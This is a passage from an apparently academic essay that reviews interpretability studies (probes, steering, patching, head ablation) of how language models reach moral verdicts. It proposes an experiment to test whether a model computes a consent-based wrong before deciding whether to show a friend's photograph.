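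The comparison with people is also weaker for reasoning before an answer. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate, but the models that Yuan's team tested became more honest. Written reasoning may therefore affect a model's decisions differently from how deliberation affects ours. We mostly have to judge people's values from what they do over many years, but researchers studying a network can also check whether an inner state for W affected the verdict, whatever explanation the model gave.

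## What has been found inside models that answer moral questions

Since late 2025, several research groups have looked for the internal states behind language models' moral answers. Some use probes to read a moral property from a model's activations, which might be whether a friend consented. Others change the verdict by pushing the activations in a chosen direction. Neither result shows that a model runs the constraint procedure. To show that, researchers would have to identify the steps that lead to the verdict and their intermediate variables, such as H and C combining into W, and W then blocking the act.

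We can't use the simple mapping account to judge these studies, because any model that answers correctly and keeps a record of its input satisfies it. The causal, mechanistic and semantic accounts set standards that a study can fail to meet.

### Reading moral properties from activations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for the five concerns that psychology's Moral Foundations Theory treats as basic to morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, plus a set about breaches of ordinary social norms. To find a direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's activations over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled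 by moral concern, and measured how far each post's activations lay along each direction.

In all 35 combinations of concern and base model (a model that has only learned to predict text), a post with the matching label outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time at the best layer, where chance would give 50%. The separation was sometimes slight. Later training strengthened the direction for care in the smaller Llama model and weakened all five directions in the smallest Qwen model.

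These results meet the first of Harding's conditions for representation, that the activations carry information about the property. But the property in these results is the kind of moral concern a text raises. A state that represents W would have to distinguish a text about a photograph that wrongs the friend from a text about one that doesn't, even when both texts raise the same concern.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked inside models while they reasoned in writing. They gave GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B 1,200 scenarios from three collections and told them to reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, take several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step drew on each. The theory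 with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time. These changes need not be a sign of confusion, since in a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4% when the models had to keep to a single theory.

In the two open models, linear probes predicted the division of points from the activations with 16.8 to 22.2% less error than a guess based only on the step number. This is a sensible baseline because utilitarian reasoning led at the third step in all three models, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting the step.

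The prompt set the order of the steps in this study, which may seem to come closest of all these studies to finding an ordered set. The theories are labels that another model gave to the text, and a step can appeal to duty without affecting the verdict. When Huang and colleagues steered the models during reasoning, the link between keeping to one theory and being accurate grew stronger in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. They estimated that steering could reduce switching between theories by at most 6.7 to 8.9%. The study shows that activations carry information about styles of argument, but it meets neither the causal nor the mechanistic standard for a moral procedure.

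In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed a model without intervening on it. They gave it 54 moral prompts and used Transluce, a tool that lists a model's active neurons with descriptions written by AI. Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one other person. About 5% of the listed neurons had ethics-related descriptions, whatever the type of prompt. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation, the highest-ranked neuron with an ethics-related description was typically third in the trolley problems and ninth in the other prompts.

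That ranking depended heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron did not count as ethical, the first ethical neuron in the trolley problems would typically rank sixth or seventh instead of third. Changing the mechanism, for example from a lever to a hypnotic trigger, reordered the top eight neurons more than changing who was on the tracks did, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant.

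Dasdan and colleagues distinguish how common or prominent such neurons are from what the neurons contribute to the verdict, which the study did not measure. They also note that a neuron can carry morally relevant information without having a moral description. For example, a neuron described as responding to hospitals might help a model to recognise a private photograph. The study suggests hypotheses to test, but it doesn't meet the standard of any of the three accounts.

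### Changing the verdict by steering

Yu and colleagues also added their directions to the models' activations while the models answered a questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to how strongly the direction was added. The researchers then built new directions using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Directions made from ten such features had a larger effect than the original ones in 17 of 20 combinations. The questionnaire measures which values a model endorses, so these results don't show how the model would work out whether a particular act wrongs someone.

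Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied decisions about particular cases. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They varied such dilemmas by spelling out the good consequences of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

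To steer one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers subtracted its activations for each original dilemma from those for the varied version and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more willing to break the rule. On 32 new dilemmas, adding the resulting direction increased the effect of the context and subtracting it reduced that effect. Steering lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points.

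This shows that the direction can influence the verdict, but the weighting makes it hard to say what the direction represents. The weighting emphasises whatever accompanies a change of verdict, which may include the verdict itself. When Sauter and Schirmer subtracted enough of the direction, the model became less willing to break the rule than in the original dilemmas. Removing only the context should have returned the model to its original answers. They also acknowledge that they did not test changes that should make no moral difference. The causal account would require a variable for, say, the victim's relationship to the agent, and predictions about what happens when only that variable changes.

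A direction can represent something moral that a decision shouldn't depend on. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to act as a character, such as Alex, who has to decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad that Alex had done, and these histories changed the models' choices. The researchers then found a direction that distinguished good histories from neutral ones. Pushing along it either way changed the choices in prompts with neutral histories, and had a larger effect than pushing along a direction for pleasant but morally neutral histories. This makes it more likely that the first direction concerns moral conduct. But Alex's past kindness isn't a reason to keep or return the credit, so a procedure that used it here would be relying on an irrelevant fact.

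*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) gives the clearest reason for caution about steering. Shi asked three models whether actions were acceptable, mentioning a rule in some questions and consequences in others. One direction separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, and another tracked whether the right answer was to permit or forbid the action. Steering Qwen2.5 7B along the first direction changed its verdicts considerably, but steering along two random directions of the same length had 37% and 45% as large an effect. Removing the first direction had almost no selective effect.

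The model may have had a backup, as Shi suggests, or it may not normally have used the direction at all. On 32 newly written questions, a probe identified the kind of question 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a keyword search. The direction also did not predict how the model reasoned when the question mentioned neither rules nor consequences. Shi concludes only that models are sensitive to how someone asks a moral question. The results support the claim that the direction can cause a change, but not the mechanistic claim that the model needs it.

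### Why steering is weak evidence for a procedure

In the photograph example, steering can change an answer without going through the step in question. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for W by subtracting one average from another, as most of these studies do. W is 1 in two of the eight cases and 0 in the other six.

| Quantity | Average when W = 1 | Average when W = 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
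| Benefit (B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harm (H) | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Consent (C) | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Benefit without harm (L1) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Benefit with consent (L2) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Decision to act | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The direction therefore partly reflects every quantity that tends to differ between the two groups, including the decision. A network that runs the two-licence procedure has no variable for W, but the researcher can still steer it with this direction. In the case where the friend refuses an embarrassing photograph, both licences are 0. Subtracting three times the direction raises both to 1, and the network shows the photograph. The researcher could easily conclude that the network had stopped registering a wrong.

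A photograph that brings no benefit would expose the mistake. Removing W from the constraint procedure doesn't change its answer in that case, because the procedure never acts without a benefit. The steered two-licence network shows the photograph anyway, because steering has created licences that the facts don't support. A steering study that reports only the average change in the verdict will miss this difference.

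Real models have directions that work this broadly. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built one from pairs of acts that were acceptable and unacceptable by non-moral standards, such as etiquette and prudence. Adding it made all 14 models they tested rate moral acts as better. It had the same effect on other acts and on descriptions, such as how a harvest went. It also raised the ratings of both the better and the worse act in a pair, so it changed the verdict without changing which facts the model had registered.

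Steering is still useful as a first test. If no reasonable change to the state thought to represent W affects the verdict, it is doubtful that the model uses that state to decide, unless a backup mechanism compensates for the change. If steering does change the verdict, many different procedures could still explain the result.

### Replacing and removing parts of the network

Patching can be more precise than steering, because it inserts a state that the network, or a closely related one, has produced. What researchers can learn from it depends on what they replace. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) used patching in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* to study the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is bad than when it is good. In one of their 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a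 deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Models rated how intentionally he caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10.

In three models that had only learned to predict text, the average ratings for bad and good side effects differed by 0.06 to 0.51 points. In versions with further training, they differed by 1.60 to 3.83. The researchers then ran each further-trained version with its state at one layer replaced by the original version's. At the best layer in each model, the difference fell to 0.03 or less. Average performance on four general tests dropped by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, although one model lost nearly 10 points on a test of truthfulness and gained about 6 on another.

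Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in particular layers, but the replacement overwrites everything the further-trained model has computed up to that point. The result is a hybrid with the early layers of the other model and the late layers of the further-trained one. The experiment shows that the late layers don't produce the bias by themselves, but it doesn't show that any single layer contains the bias, or what the earlier layers pass on. The difference would also be zero if the hybrid gave every scenario the same rating. The experiment establishes a causal contribution, but it doesn't identify an intermediate variable, which the causal account requires, or a part with a specific job, which the mechanistic account requires.

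Liga and colleagues studied smaller parts called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. They gave models pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", followed by "is morally" or just "is". They measured how much more strongly the model favoured words like "good" over words like "wrong" for the better act. To find the important heads, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved. They selected ten heads in each model this way.

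The researchers then tested these ten heads on new pairs. Eighty concerned morality, 107 concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 were descriptions that did not concern anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories had checked the pairs. The heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the word "morally" was present and 0.90 when it was not. Without the new pairs, the researchers might have mistaken a general evaluation mechanism for a specifically moral one.

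The models relied on these heads. When the prompt included "morally", removing them reduced the preference for the better act by 23% in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from a separate collection, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. When the models had to choose between two acts labelled A and B, removing these heads did more damage than removing any random set in only about half of the models. Giving a verdict in words and choosing between labelled acts may therefore depend on partly different mechanisms.

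Features from sparse autoencoders were even less specific. Most of those that had seemed moral responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. For descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, they were 70 to 99% as active as for moral ones.

The models nevertheless represented which kind of norm was involved. When completing "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category for 81 to 92% of the prompts. In seven of the eight models, removing the direction that carried this information lowered the preference for the better act in moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and had less effect on other pairs.

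This study comes closest to the mechanistic standard, because Liga and colleagues find parts the models need and compare them with randomly chosen parts. But they say they can't tell exactly what the heads compute. The heads don't meet the semantic standard, because they respond to too many norms to represent a wrong to someone. This doesn't count against the constraint procedure, since a model could work out W first and then pass it to a general evaluation mechanism. The study can't show whether this happens with consent, because it groups consent with harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty.

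None of these eight studies identifies an ordered set of steps with its intermediate variables. Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on refusal doesn't either, because it copied moral content between requests without separating it into facts and a conclusion. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, checks proposed procedures with interchange interventions on their variables, but none of the eight studies tests a moral procedure this way. Finding a contribution by patching is not enough to establish a procedure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning by Heimersheim and Nanda that such a result holds for a particular set-up and is not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm.

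Anthropic's tracing of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 went further than any of the moral studies, because it found two processes and the partial results they combine. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) set out several procedures by which GPT-2, an early language model, might add three numbers, and searched each layer for their intermediate variables. It could locate the separate numbers up to the fourth layer, but only the total by the eleventh. In many of the layers between, the model partly represented several quantities, and the paper proposed combining procedures that apply to different inputs. A model might also mix procedures when it decides about consent.

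### A study that could settle the question for one model

The claim to test should be narrow. Suppose a researcher thinks an open model uses the constraint procedure to decide whether a host may show a friend's photograph. In this procedure, the model computes W from harm and consent, and W blocks the act however large the benefit. The model must answer "show" or "withhold" immediately. This limits the claim to a single forward pass, so the researcher doesn't have to consider written reasoning.

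The researcher needs stories that vary five facts independently: B, H, C, whether a hurried reader would think the friend had agreed, and whether the host acts secretly. This gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of each storyline, so 300 storylines would give 9,600 stories. The researcher could use 100 storylines to search for the variables and 200 to test them. In every story, the friend should agree to one photograph and refuse another, so that the topic of consent is always present. People who have not seen the model's answers should check who is harmed and who has consented.

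The answers alone can rule out some rival explanations. If the model follows the friend's actual wishes even when a hurried reader would misunderstand them, it is not predicting that reader's approval. If its answers stay the same whether or not the act is secret, it is not reacting to secrecy. Adding stories with a large benefit and a slight harm would show whether it weighs a wrong against the benefit. If the model's answers match the constraint procedure's in fewer than, say, 95% of the stories, the researcher should reject or narrow the claim before looking inside the model.

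A model that answered correctly might be running the two-licence procedure, looking up its answer from harm and consent without combining them, or using a general score for how bad an act seems. To distinguish these, the researcher should search for states that carry H, C and W, and then replace them in the test stories. The replacements below give different results for the constraint procedure and a rival.

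| Story being processed | Replacement | Constraint procedure | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend refuses an embarrassing picture that would amuse the guests | W, from a harmless picture that would amuse nobody | show | withhold (two-licence) |
| The friend agrees to an amusing but embarrassing picture | only C, after W has formed, from a story with a refusal | show | withhold (lookup) |
| The friend agrees to a harmless, amusing picture | W, from a story where showing an agreed picture would rudely interrupt a toast | show | withhold (general score) |
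| A harmless picture would bring a large benefit | W, from a slightly embarrassing picture that the friend refused | withhold | show (weighing) |
| The friend refuses an embarrassing picture that would amuse the guests | W, from the hospital photograph with the overlooked refusal | withhold | show (approval) |

The last two rows test rival explanations that the model's answers may already have ruled out for the model as a whole. They are still worth including because the state the researcher found might track approval or the size of a harm while another part of the model corrects the answer.

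The researcher also has to show that consent normally affects the verdict through W, which steering can't do. Let *T* be the change in the model's preference for "show" when the friend's refusal becomes an agreement. Let *D* be the change that remains when the researcher makes the same edit to the story but holds W at its old value. The share of the effect that passes through W is

1 − *D*/*T*.

Suppose the edit normally raises the preference from −2 to 2, so *T* is 4. If the preference rises only from −2 to −1.6 when W is held fixed, *D* is 0.4 and 90% of the effect passes through W. If W were an unused by-product, *D* would be about as large as *T*. To establish the order of the steps, the researcher should also change H and C in earlier layers and check that W changes as it should under the procedure.

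The search should find W less well in a copy of the model with random weights, and replacing other states of the same size should not produce the predicted answers. The other controls for alignment maps also apply. Following Liga and colleagues, the researcher should include non-moral stories with the same logical form, such as one about a machine that breaks if it gets hot without ventilation. If the state for W also registers a broken machine, it probably represents any kind of problem.

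As another control, the researcher can build small networks that run the constraint procedure and others that run the two-licence procedure, and check that the method tells them apart. Without this check, a failure to find W in the language model could mean that the method doesn't work.

The researcher should decide in advance what would count against the claim. One reasonable standard is that the constraint procedure must predict at least 90% of the answers in every row of the table, on test stories not used in the search. With one replacement from each of the 200 test storylines, the margin of error at 90% is about 4 percentage points. The claim fails if a rival predicts the answers in its row better, if less than half of the effect of consent passes through W, or if a copy with random weights does as well. Results between these limits would suggest a mixture of procedures, and the researcher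 should report which stories follow which procedure.
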